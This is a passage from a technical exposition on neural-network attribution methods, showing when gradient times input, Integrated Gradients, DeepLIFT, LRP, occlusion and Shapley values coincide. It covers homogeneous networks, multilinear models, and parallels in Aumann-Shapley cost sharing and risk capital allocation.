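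The general property behind this is positive homogeneity. A function is positively homogeneous of degree $k$ if

$$f(ax)=a^k f(x)\qquad\text{for every }a>0.$$

The running example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ has degree 1, and so does $\min(x_1,x_2)$. The product $x_1x_2$ has degree 2, because doubling both features quadruples it.

### One gradient instead of many

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that if $f$ is positively homogeneous of degree $k\ge1$, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input divided by $k$. Write $\partial_i f$ for the partial derivative with respect to feature $i$. Differentiating both sides of the definition with respect to $x_i$ gives $a\,\partial_i f(ax)=a^k\,\partial_i f(x)$, and therefore

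$$\partial_i f(ax)=a^{k-1}\,\partial_i f(x).$$

The derivative at any point between zero and the input is thus a known multiple of the derivative at the input, and the integral simplifies:

$$x_i\int_0^1\partial_i f(\alpha x)\,d\alpha
= x_i\,\partial_i f(x)\int_0^1\alpha^{k-1}\,d\alpha
=\frac1k\,x_i\,\partial_i f(x).$$

The integral starts just above zero because $f$ may have no derivative at zero. The last integral is finite for every positive $k$, so the result also holds for degrees between 0 and 1.

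This explains why gradient times input was twice Integrated Gradients for $x_1x_2$, which has degree 2, and three times Integrated Gradients for $(x_1+x_2)^3$, which has degree 3. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives a more lopsided case, $x_1^{100}x_2$. Integrated Gradients assigns $100/101$ of the output to $x_1$ and $1/101$ to $x_2$, in proportion to their exponents. Gradient times input assigns 100 times the output to $x_1$ and the output itself to $x_2$, so each attribution is 101 times as large.

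When a function mixes terms of different degrees, no single factor converts gradient times input into Integrated Gradients. For $x^3-2x^2$, gradient times input is $3x^3-4x^2$, while Integrated Gradients gives $x^3-2x^2$. They are equal only at $x=0$ and $x=1$, so the match at $x=1$ in the first section was a coincidence.

Hesse and colleagues wanted this result to speed up attribution. Some training methods penalize a network for relying on unwanted features, so they need new attributions at every training step. On a homogeneous network, a single gradient evaluation is enough to compute Integrated Gradients exactly.

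### The converse

For degree 1, the result also runs the other way. Suppose that gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients from zero at every input. Integrated Gradients is complete, so the totals satisfy

$$\sum_i x_i\,\partial_i f(x)=f(x)-f(0).$$

Now fix $x$ and let $g(a)=f(ax)-f(0)$, the change in output after moving a fraction $a$ of the way from zero to $x$ (or beyond it, if $a>1$). By the chain rule, and then by the equation above applied at the point $ax$,

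$$g'(a)=\sum_i x_i\,\partial_i f(ax)=\frac{g(a)}{a}.$$

The derivative of $g(a)/a$ is therefore zero. So $g(a)=a\,g(1)$, which says that $f(ax)-f(0)=a\,(f(x)-f(0))$. In other words, $f-f(0)$ is positively homogeneous of degree 1.

This is one half of Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, states the whole theorem for continuously differentiable functions, that $f$ is homogeneous of degree $k$ if and only if $\sum_i x_i\,\partial_i f(x)=k f(x)$. The argument also holds for a ReLU network, despite its kinks. On most rays from zero the kinks are isolated points and $g(a)/a$ is constant between them, so by continuity it is constant along the whole ray. If a ray runs inside a kink, the equation holds on the rays next to it and extends to that ray by continuity.

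The proof used only the attribution totals, so if gradient times input is complete at every input, it must equal Integrated Gradients feature by feature. Comparing $\sum_i x_i\,\partial_i f(x)$ with $f(x)-f(0)$ takes one backward pass and the outputs at $x$ and $0$. A mismatch at a single input, like the earlier one for $f_b=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-0.2)$ at $(2,1)$, shows that the two methods differ there.

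Smooth functions can meet the condition only if they are linear. Tasche derives this from the formula for the derivatives. If $f$ is homogeneous of degree 1, then $\partial_i f(ax)=\partial_i f(x)$ for every positive $a$. As $a$ shrinks to zero, $\partial_i f(ax)$ approaches $\partial_i f(0)$, provided the derivative is continuous at zero. So $\partial_i f(x)$ equals $\partial_i f(0)$ for every $x$, which means the partial derivatives are constant. A tanh or softplus network therefore satisfies the equality at every input only if it computes a linear function.

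A smooth network can come close, though, if we replace the ReLU in $f$ with the sharpened softplus $\ln(1+e^{cz})/c$, which approaches the ReLU as $c$ grows. At $(2,1)$ with $c=10$, gradient times input is almost exactly $(2,-1)$ and Integrated Gradients gives $(1.861,-0.931)$, a gap of 7%. With $c=100$ the gap is 0.7%. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Integrated Gradients on such approximations converges to Integrated Gradients on the ReLU network, provided the path does not run along a kink.

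### Which layers keep the property

A network is homogeneous of degree 1 if every layer is, because each layer passes the factor $a$ on to the next.

| Operation | What happens when its input is multiplied by $a>0$ | Degree 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer or convolution without bias | $W(ax)=a\,Wx$ | yes |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | no sign changes, so each output scales by $a$ | yes |
| Average pooling | the average scales by $a$ | yes |
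| Max pooling | the same unit is largest, and its value scales by $a$ | yes |
| Skip connection $x+h(x)$ | $ax+h(ax)=a\,(x+h(x))$ if $h$ has degree 1 | yes |
| Linear layer with bias | $aWx+b$ instead of $a\,(Wx+b)$ | no |
| tanh, sigmoid, softplus | the output follows a curve | no |

Hesse and colleagues conclude that removing the bias from each layer makes many standard image networks homogeneous, including AlexNet, VGG and a variant of ResNet. In their experiments, this lowered accuracy only slightly. Homogeneity also requires removing the stored mean that batch normalization subtracts at test time and the learned constant it adds.

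Degrees multiply across layers, so a bias-free network with three hidden layers of squared ReLUs has degree $2^3=8$, and gradient times input is eight times Integrated Gradients. A skip connection around one of these layers would add terms of different degrees, and the relation would no longer hold.

An otherwise bias-free network can keep the bias of its linear output layer, and gradient times input will still equal Integrated Gradients. Hesse and colleagues remove every bias, and they point out that even $ax+b$ is not homogeneous, because it equals $b$ at zero. But the converse above requires only $f-f(0)$ to be homogeneous, and adding a constant to the output doesn't change any gradient. Hidden biases can also cancel, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$, which equals $x+1$.

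When a classifier is homogeneous and black is 0, dimming an image by half halves every logit and every attribution but leaves the predicted class unchanged. Halving the logits also brings the softmax probabilities closer together, so Hesse and colleagues' description of the softmax output as unaffected by contrast is true only of the predicted class. A completely black image gives every class a logit of 0, and therefore the same probability, even when some classes are much more common than others.

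### DeepLIFT joins the other methods

DeepLIFT Rescale uses the slope of each activation between its baseline state and its actual state. Suppose that the baseline is zero, the network has no biases and every activation function satisfies $h(0)=0$. In the baseline run, each first-layer pre-activation is a weighted sum of zeros, so the first layer outputs $h(0)=0$. The second layer then also receives only zeros, and so on up to the output. With every reference value at zero, the Rescale slope becomes

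$$\frac{h(z)-h(z')}{z-z'}=\frac{h(z)-0}{z-0}=\frac{h(z)}{z},$$

which is the slope epsilon-LRP uses. Both methods multiply it by the same weights and finally by $x_i$, so they are equal. This is the second part of Proposition 3 of Ancona and colleagues, and it holds for ReLU and tanh alike. (A unit with $z$ exactly zero is an exception, as it was for linear models.) For max pooling, Ancona and colleagues keep the ordinary derivative, as the public DeepLIFT code did at the time, so the equality extends to networks with pooling layers.

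On a bias-free ReLU network, four methods coincide. Gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients by homogeneity and epsilon-LRP by the cancellation in the previous section, and epsilon-LRP equals DeepLIFT because all the reference values are zero. At $(2,1)$, all four give $(2,-1)$ for $f$. Occlusion and the baseline Shapley value need not match them, because they switch features one at a time, which takes the input off the ray from zero. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the four methods agree with each other but not with occlusion or the Shapley value.

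On a bias-free tanh network, only the equality between DeepLIFT and epsilon-LRP is guaranteed. Take

$$F(x_1,x_2)=\tanh\bigl(\tanh(3x_1)+\tanh(x_2)\bigr)$$

at $(1,1)$, where the output is 0.94.

| Method, zero baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT Rescale and epsilon-LRP | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Gradient times input | 0.003 | 0.047 | 0.05 |

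The inner unit for $x_1$ rises mostly early on the path, while the outer tanh is still steep, and this increases the Integrated Gradients attribution to $x_1$. DeepLIFT applies one average slope of the outer tanh to both features, so the timing doesn't affect its attributions. At the input itself, all the units except the one for $x_2$ are nearly flat, so gradient times input gives both features attributions close to zero.

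The example needs two layers of tanh units because, with a single hidden layer and a linear output, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are equal for any activation function, any biases and any baseline. The result for a linear score passed through one nonlinearity applies to each hidden unit separately, and both methods add up the units' attributions.

### The same theorem in economics and finance

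Integrated Gradients is an old formula in a new setting. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe it as the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method applied to machine learning. In the original problem, a producer makes $x_1,\dots,x_n$ units of $n$ goods at a joint cost $C(x)$ and wants prices that recover the cost exactly. The Aumann-Shapley price of good $i$ is its marginal cost averaged over a proportional expansion of output from nothing to $x$:

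$$p_i=\int_0^1\partial_i C(tx)\,dt.$$

The revenue from good $i$ is $x_ip_i$, which is Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Marginal cost pricing instead sets the price to $\partial_iC(x)$, so its revenue from good $i$ is gradient times input.

According to Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, Billera, Heath and Raanan first proposed these prices for telephone billing, and Cornell University adopted them for its internal bills. Billera and Heath then showed that a few axioms determine the prices uniquely, as did Mirman and Tauman independently in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices* (1982).

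Samet and Tauman drop the axiom that revenue equals cost. The remaining four axioms require that prices not depend on the units, that goods with the same effect on cost have the same price, that prices add up when costs do, and that a good that never reduces cost not have a negative price. Every pricing rule that satisfies these four is a weighted combination of the marginal costs along the line from zero to $x$. Equal weights give Aumann-Shapley prices, and putting all the weight on $x$ gives marginal cost prices.

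Under constant returns to scale, doubling all outputs doubles the cost, so $C$ has degree 1 and the marginal costs are the same all along the line from zero to the output vector. Any weights that sum to 1 then produce the same prices. For attribution, this means that evaluating the gradient of a bias-free ReLU network halfway to the zero baseline, or a tenth of the way, gives the same result. *Value Allocation with Economies of Scale* (Spulber, 1986) states that the Aumann-Shapley value coincides with the competitive allocation when the cost function is homogeneous of degree one.

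The cost function $C=\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$ has constant returns. Producing 3 units of the first good and 4 of the second costs 5. The marginal costs are 0.6 and 0.8, and charging them as prices brings in $1.8+3.2=5$. If the cost function were $x_1^2+x_2^2$ instead, the same output would cost 25. Marginal cost prices would be 6 and 8 and would bring in 50, which is twice the cost because the function is homogeneous of degree 2. Aumann-Shapley prices would be 3 and 4 and would bring in 25.

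Banks and insurers use the same theorem to divide risk capital, the money they hold against losses, among the parts of a portfolio. Many risk measures have degree 1, because doubling every position doubles the possible loss. Under the Euler principle, each position's share is its size times the derivative of total risk with respect to that size, and by Euler's theorem the shares sum to the total. If the two quantities above are holdings of 3 and 4 in independent assets, each with a standard deviation of 1, the portfolio's standard deviation is 5 and the shares are again 1.8 and 3.2.

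In finance, the counterpart of occlusion is the total risk minus the risk without the position. Here it gives contributions of 1 and 2, which add up to only 3. Tasche reports that these with-without contributions never exceed the Euler contributions if the risk measure is smooth, has degree 1 and rewards diversification. Such a measure is convex, so risk falls more slowly as a position shrinks, and removing the whole position reduces risk by less than the initial slope suggests.

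Denault (2001), in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, argues for using the Aumann-Shapley value to allocate risk capital. Tsanakas (2009), in *To split or not to split*, notes that this value reduces to the Euler principle when the risk measure is homogeneous of degree 1. But some risk measures grow more than proportionally with portfolio size, and their marginal contributions do not sum to the total risk. Tsanakas uses the Aumann-Shapley value for these measures, much as someone explaining a network with biases might choose Integrated Gradients over gradient times input.

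Economists have also dealt with paths that run along a kink. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the two features are tied along the whole path, so the derivatives and Integrated Gradients are undefined. The function is homogeneous of degree 1, but that doesn't supply the missing derivatives. *Cost sharing* (Haimanko, 2001) extends Aumann-Shapley prices to piecewise linear costs by averaging the derivatives found in random directions away from the path. Here each feature is the larger one in half the directions, so each gets one half.

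### Moving the baseline and adding a bias

The biased running example shows what happens without homogeneity. The unit in $f_b$ is on for only the last 80% of the path from zero to $(2,1)$, so Integrated Gradients gives

$$0.8\times(2,-1)=(1.6,-0.8).$$

The DeepLIFT slope is $(0.8-0)/(0.8-(-0.2))=0.8$, which gives the same attributions. Gradient times input and epsilon-LRP still give $(2,-1)$, so the four methods now agree only in pairs.

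The size of the gap depends on how large the input is compared with the bias. At $(20,10)$ the unit is off for only the first 2% of the path, so Integrated Gradients gives $(19.6,-9.8)$, compared with $(20,-10)$ for gradient times input. The sign of the bias can matter too. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+0.5)$ is already on at zero and stays on along the path to $(2,1)$, so all four methods give $(2,-1)$ there despite the bias.

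A nonzero baseline can break the equality even without biases. The natural counterpart of gradient times input is then gradient times difference, $(x_i-x'_i)\,\partial_i f(x)$. The table gives its values for $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at $(2,1)$, where the gradient is $(1,-1)$.

| Baseline | Unit on the path | Gradient times difference | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | on throughout | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
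| (1, 0) | on throughout | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (0, 1) | off, then on halfway | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |

The path from $(0,1)$ crosses the kink of the ReLU halfway along, so the average derivative with respect to $x_1$ is one half, while the derivative at the input is 1.

What matters is the gradient along the path. If it is constant, Integrated Gradients equals gradient times difference, whether or not the function is homogeneous. On a ReLU network there is a simple way to check this. The inputs that share one on-off pattern of the ReLUs form a convex region, so if every unit has the same state at the baseline and at the input, no unit switches anywhere between them. DeepLIFT agrees as well in this case, since every unit's slope is 1 if the unit is on at both ends and 0 if it is off at both ends. Two forward passes are enough to find out. (With max pooling, the same unit must also win each pool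 at both ends.)

A constant gradient along the path is enough to make the two attributions equal at a given input, but it isn't necessary, because changes in the gradient can cancel, as they do for $x^3-2x^2$ at $x=1$. For the attributions to be equal at every input, $f(x'+u)-f(x')$ must be homogeneous of degree 1 in the displacement $u$, by the earlier proof with $x'$ in place of zero. Only linear models satisfy this for every baseline, because the gradient would have to be constant along every straight line, and therefore the same everywhere, since any two points lie on a line.

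### Is zero arbitrary?

Ancona and colleagues call the zero baseline "reasonable, although arbitrary". They find it reasonable because even networks with biases often output a value close to zero for an all-zero input. But a feature's actual value can also be zero, which makes it indistinguishable from a missing feature. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that features close to zero tend to get small attributions, which can be misleading.

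Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turn the arbitrariness into an objection. Add a constant vector $m$ to every input, and change each first-layer bias from $b$ to $b-w\cdot m$, where $w$ contains the unit's weights. The pre-activations don't change:

$$w\cdot(x+m)+b-w\cdot m=w\cdot x+b.$$

The two networks have the same weights, gradients and predictions, but their gradient times input attributions differ by $m_i\,\partial_i f(x)$. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should give both networks the same attributions, a requirement they call input invariance.

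They tested this on handwritten digits with a ReLU network that classified 98.3% of them correctly. One version of the network took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same images with values from −1 to 0. The raw gradients were identical. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline each produced different heatmaps for the two versions. Integrated Gradients with a black image as the baseline produced the same heatmaps for both, because the black image shifted from 0 to −1 along with the data.

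They then chose shifts to manipulate the heatmaps. When $m$ was a checkerboard, its pattern appeared in the heatmaps, even with the black baseline. They also drew a cat and solved for the $m$ that would make gradient times input reproduce the drawing. If $\hat s$ is the desired heatmap, this requires $x_i+m_i=\hat s_i/\partial_i f(x)$. A cat still appeared in the explanation of the digit after they limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible.

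The unbiased running example shows how the objection applies to the equality theorem. Shifting its inputs by $m=(1,0)$ changes the input $(2,1)$ to $(3,1)$ and the network to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-1)$.

| Method | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Gradient times input and epsilon-LRP | (2, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) |
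| Integrated Gradients, baseline moved to (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

The shift has introduced a bias, so the network is no longer homogeneous and two methods that used to agree no longer do.

The last row gives the main reply, which is that zero stands for a different input in the shifted network than in the original. In the digit experiment, it changed from an empty background to an image filled entirely with pen stroke, so the attributions differ because they compare the input with a different image. Integrated Gradients satisfies affine scale invariance, the axiom illustrated earlier by the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, so its attributions stay the same if the baseline moves with the data. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this axiom to help single out Integrated Gradients among attribution methods. The uniform black image was likewise the wrong baseline for the checkerboard-shifted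 data, because the shift had turned the original black image into a checkerboard.

This reply works for methods with an explicit baseline, and replacing gradient times input with gradient times difference is an easy fix. The reply doesn't work for gradient times input and epsilon-LRP in their usual form, because whoever chose the pixel encoding also chose the baseline, probably without meaning to.

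Kindermans and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to normalize the data before computing attributions. Subtracting the mean, for example, cancels any constant shift and makes the mean input the implicit baseline. They warn that normalization isn't a systematic solution, because it might not cancel other transformations of the input. The other remedy is PatternAttribution, a method that derives its reference points from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift doesn't affect. This method passed all their tests.

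A further reply for homogeneous networks is that they have no biases to absorb a shift, so the construction makes them non-homogeneous. Zero is also a special point for such a network, because every class has a logit of 0 there and the gradient is constant along each ray from it. But zero may be neutral for the model without being neutral for the user. If a developer subtracts the average image before training, a zero input represents that blurry average, not an empty picture.

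The special point is not always unique. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ is homogeneous around every point with $x_1=x_2$, and it outputs 0 at all of them. At the input $(2,1)$, the baseline $(0,0)$ gives attributions of $(2,-1)$, the baseline $(1,1)$ gives $(1,0)$, and the baseline $(3,3)$ gives $(-1,2)$. Gradient times difference, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agree for each baseline, but both features' attributions change sign between the first baseline and the last.

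## Additive and multilinear models: when Shapley values match gradient-based attributions

Homogeneity keeps the gradient constant on the straight line from the baseline to the input, and Integrated Gradients uses the gradient only along this line. Occlusion and the baseline Shapley value use the model's outputs at inputs where some features have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. With two features, these inputs are the corners of a rectangle, and the straight line is its diagonal. The gradient along the diagonal doesn't determine the outputs at the other two corners. Whether Integrated Gradients agrees with occlusion and the baseline Shapley value depends instead on how the features interact.

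### Additive models

In an additive model,

$$f(x)=c+\sum_i g_i(x_i),$$

the features don't interact at all. Switching feature $i$ changes only its own term, so occlusion and the baseline Shapley value both give $g_i(x_i)-g_i(x'_i)$, by the same cancellation as on a linear model. For Integrated Gradients, the partial derivative is $g_i'$ at the feature's current value, and the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

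$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i'\bigl(x'_i+\alpha(x_i-x'_i)\bigr)\,d\alpha=g_i(x_i)-g_i(x'_i).$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) shows that two conditions determine a complete method's attributions for an additive model. The attributions for a sum of functions must equal the sum of the attributions for each function, and a feature that a function ignores must get zero. Feature $i$ then gets the whole change in its own term $g_i$ and nothing from the other terms. DeepLIFT Rescale gives the same attributions when the network computes each $g_i$ in a separate branch, because the method is complete and each branch has only one feature to receive the change.

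Gradient times input gives $x_i\,g_i'(x_i)$, which usually differs from what the other methods give. As shown earlier, it matches them from a zero baseline at every input only if each $g_i$ is a constant plus a function that is linear on either side of zero. For $\sqrt{x_1}+x_2^2$ at $(4,3)$, the other three methods give $(2,9)$. Gradient times input gives $(1,18)$, halving the first contribution because $\sqrt{x_1}$ flattens as $x_1$ grows and doubling the second because $x_2^2$ steepens.

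### When the derivative misses part of the change

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, state the additive result for components that are differentiable almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set of total length zero. That condition is too weak. Let $g(t)$ be 0 for $t<0.5$ and 1 for $t\ge 0.5$. The output rises by 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, so the Shapley value and occlusion are both 1. But Integrated Gradients is 0, because the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist.

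Feng and colleagues define Integrated Gradients only for continuous functions, which excludes this step, but Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can also disagree on continuous functions. The Cantor staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients is 0, while the Shapley value is 1. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) uses this function to show a gap in the original proof that Integrated Gradients is complete. That proof also assumed only continuity and differentiability almost everywhere.

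The methods agree for every baseline and input if and only if the components are absolutely continuous. Absolute continuity means that the change in $g_i$ between any two points equals the integral of its derivative, which is the condition the methods need to agree.

Lerma and Lucas and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) both prove completeness for models that are not additive, under a slightly stronger condition. The model's slopes must stay below a fixed bound, and the model must be differentiable at almost every point of the path. ReLU networks meet the first requirement but fail the second only if part of the path runs along a kink. The square root in the example above has an infinite slope at zero, but it is absolutely continuous, so the additive result still covers it.

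The step function matters in practice because decision trees are built from steps. If every tree in an ensemble splits only once, the ensemble is additive, so occlusion and the Shapley value agree, while Integrated Gradients gives zero to every feature. Feng and colleagues recommend baseline Shapley values as the more general method because of tree-based models.

### Products and Owen's extension

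A multilinear model is a sum of products of distinct features, such as $2x_1-x_1x_2+5x_1x_2x_3$. Its output is linear in each feature when the others are fixed. A regression with interaction terms has this form. Sun and Sundararajan prove that Integrated Gradients equals the baseline Shapley value on such a model for every baseline.

They give a direct calculation, as do Feng and colleagues for a single product, but there is a shorter route through a construction that Guillermo Owen published in 1972. Take any game, with $v(S)$ the value when the features in $S$ are on. Now switch on each feature $i$ independently with probability $p_i$. The expected value is

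$$\tilde v(p)=\sum_{S}v(S)\prod_{i\in S}p_i\prod_{i\notin S}(1-p_i).$$

This is Owen's multilinear extension of the game. It is linear in each $p_i$ and equals $v(S)$ when the probabilities are 1 for the features in $S$ and 0 for the rest. No other multilinear function has these values at the corners of the cube, as *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) proves. Owen's theorem is that the Shapley value is the integral of the extension's slope along the diagonal:

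$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\tilde v}{\partial p_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the full formula for the slope at $t$, which is the expected effect of switching on feature $i$ when each other feature is already on with probability $t$. The average of this slope over $t$ is the Shapley value. To show this, we can switch on each feature at a random time between 0 and 1. All orders are equally likely, so the expected effect of switching on feature $i$ is its Shapley value. If feature $i$ is switched on at time $t$, each other feature is already on with probability $t$, so the expected effect is the slope at $t$, and averaging over $t$ gives the integral.

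Now let $f$ be multilinear, and move each feature a fraction $p_i$ of the way from its baseline value to its actual value:

$$F(p)=f\bigl(x'_1+p_1(x_1-x'_1),\dots,x'_n+p_n(x_n-x'_n)\bigr).$$

$F$ is multilinear in $p$, and at the corners it equals $v(S)$, so it must be $\tilde v$. In other words, moving a feature halfway has the same effect on the output as switching it on with probability one half has on the expected output. By the chain rule, the slope of $F$ on the diagonal is

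$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}(t,\dots,t)=(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i},$$

and its integral from 0 to 1 is Integrated Gradients. By Owen's theorem, the same integral is the Shapley value.

Sundararajan and Najmi also connect Shapley values to Integrated Gradients by dividing each feature's change into many small steps and computing Shapley values with each step as a separate player. As the steps shrink, a path that takes them in random order follows the diagonal more closely, and on a smooth model each feature's total approaches its Integrated Gradients attribution. On a multilinear model, the two are equal even with a single step per feature.

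Both methods are linear in the model, so they also agree on the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one with absolutely continuous components. They agree for each baseline, so their averages over baselines drawn from the data also agree, even if the features are correlated.

### Two pairs of methods on a product

For $x_1x_2$ at $(2,3)$ with a zero baseline, the output is 6. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give $(3,3)$. Occlusion and gradient times input both give $(6,6)$.

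The second match holds for all multilinear models. The output is linear in each feature when the others are fixed, so resetting one feature to its baseline lowers the output by exactly the slope for that feature times its difference from the baseline. Occlusion therefore equals gradient times difference for every baseline, and gradient times input when the baseline is zero. Both methods assign the full value of a product to each feature in it, so their attributions here sum to 12.

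With a general baseline, the change in $x_1x_2$ has three parts:

$$x_1x_2-x'_1x'_2=(x_1-x'_1)\,x'_2+x'_1\,(x_2-x'_2)+(x_1-x'_1)(x_2-x'_2).$$

When a function is the product of two features, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature the change it causes alone plus half of the joint effect of changing both. Sun and Sundararajan apply this to investment analysis, where a fund's gain in an asset class is the amount invested times the return, and analysts compare that gain with a benchmark's. The standard analysis reports the joint effect as a separate term, which Sun and Sundararajan say yields no insight. Suppose the benchmark has 200 dollars at a 5% return and the fund has 300 dollars at 10%, so their gains are 10 and 30 dollars. Of the 20-dollar difference, 5 dollars come from the larger investment alone, 10 from the higher return alone and 5 from the joint effect.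 Splitting the joint effect equally attributes 7.50 dollars to the larger investment and 12.50 to the higher return.

The overcounting can be severe with three factors. In another of their examples, a firm's spending on an imported good is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both attribute about 8.6 of this increase to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate. Gradient times difference and occlusion give 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5 instead of 86.

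Even when two methods agree, their attributions depend on which variables the model uses. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays for clicks on search ads and on other websites. The cost per click doubles from 1 to 2 dollars for search ads and from 1 to 2 cents on the other websites. Search clicks stay at 100, while clicks on the other websites rise from 100 to 10,000, so total spending rises from 101 to 400 dollars. If the model has a cost per click and a click count for each kind of ad, both methods attribute about +150 dollars to the two costs per click. If the model uses only total clicks and the average cost per click, the average cost falls from 50.5 to about 4 cents, and both methods attribute about −2,400 dollars to it. Sun and Sundararajan consider the first answer more meaningful, which seems right, since neither cost per click fell.

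The equality also reduces the computation needed for exact Shapley values, which in general require the model's output at all $2^n$ corners. On a multilinear model, the derivative along the straight line is a polynomial in $\alpha$ of degree at most $n-1$. Gaussian quadrature, a standard rule for choosing and weighting sample points, integrates it exactly with about $n/2$ points. For 20 features, this means computing 10 gradients instead of more than a million outputs. Sun and Sundararajan give a different algorithm, whose running time grows with the number of products and the square of the number of features.

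These results apply to Shapley values of the whole model. Deep SHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee's paper, applies Shapley values one layer at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi show that its results then depend on how the network arranges the computation. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature one third. If the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then the result by $x_3$, Deep SHAP gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ one quarter each and $x_3$ one half.

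### Squares and other interactions

Squaring one factor separates Integrated Gradients from the Shapley value. The table compares the two products at $(2,3)$ with a zero baseline.

| Method | $x_1x_2$, output 6 | $x_1x_2^2$, output 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 3, 3 | 6, 12 |
| Baseline Shapley value | 3, 3 | 9, 9 |
| Gradient times input | 6, 6 | 18, 36 |
| Occlusion | 6, 6 | 18, 18 |

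Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain that, from a zero baseline, the Shapley value divides a product of powers equally among its features because the product is zero until all of them take their input values. Integrated Gradients instead divides it in proportion to the exponents, as it did for $x_1^{100}x_2$. They call the equal split naive, given the structure of the function.

The equal split has an advantage, however, when a feature is recorded on a different scale. Suppose $x_2$ is the side of a square, and someone records the area $u=x_2^2$ instead. The model becomes $x_1u$, and Integrated Gradients now gives 9 to each feature, although the predictions and the object described are the same. The Shapley value gives 9 to each feature in both cases. Sun and Sundararajan point out that the Shapley value is unaffected by any order-preserving change of scale, while Integrated Gradients is unaffected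 only by changes of unit and zero point.

Integrated Gradients can give different attributions for two models that make the same predictions on all real data, even when their Shapley values are the same. If both features only take the values 0 and 1, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2^2$ are identical. At $(1,1)$, the Shapley value gives each feature one half in both models. Integrated Gradients gives $(1/2,1/2)$ for the first and $(1/3,2/3)$ for the second, because it uses gradients at fractional inputs, which never occur in the data.

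For two features, there is a formula for the gap. Draw the rectangle between the baseline and the input, assuming both features increase. The diagonal divides it into an upper triangle, where $x_2$ has completed more of its change than $x_1$, and a lower triangle, where it has completed less. By a version of Stokes' theorem that Sun and Sundararajan use,

$$\mathrm{IG}_2-\phi_2=\frac12\left(\iint_{\text{upper}}\frac{\partial^2f}{\partial x_1\partial x_2}\,dx_1dx_2-\iint_{\text{lower}}\frac{\partial^2f}{\partial x_1\partial x_2}\,dx_1dx_2\right).$$

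The mixed derivative measures how much one feature changes the other's slope. For $x_1x_2$ it is 1 everywhere, and the triangles have equal areas, so the gap is zero. For $x_1x_2^2$ it is $2x_2$, which is larger on average in the upper triangle. Its integrals over the upper and lower triangles are 12 and 6, and half their difference is 3, the gap between 12 and 9 in the table.

Sun and Sundararajan use this relation to prove the converse. If the methods agree for every baseline and input, the two integrals are equal for every rectangle. By comparing rectangles in different places, they show that the mixed derivative must be constant. With more than two features, the argument applies to each pair, and the model must be the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one.

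The proof assumes that the mixed derivatives are continuous, which rules out ReLU networks, but smoothing extends it to them. Averaging a network over small random shifts of its input gives a smooth function. If Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree on the network for every baseline and input, they also agree on this average, which must therefore be multilinear plus additive. Shrinking the shifts to zero gives the same form for the network itself. A ReLU network has bounded slopes, but the slope of $x_1x_2$ in $x_1$ grows without limit as $x_2$ does, so the product terms must vanish. The two methods therefore agree on a ReLU network for every baseline and input only if the network is additive.

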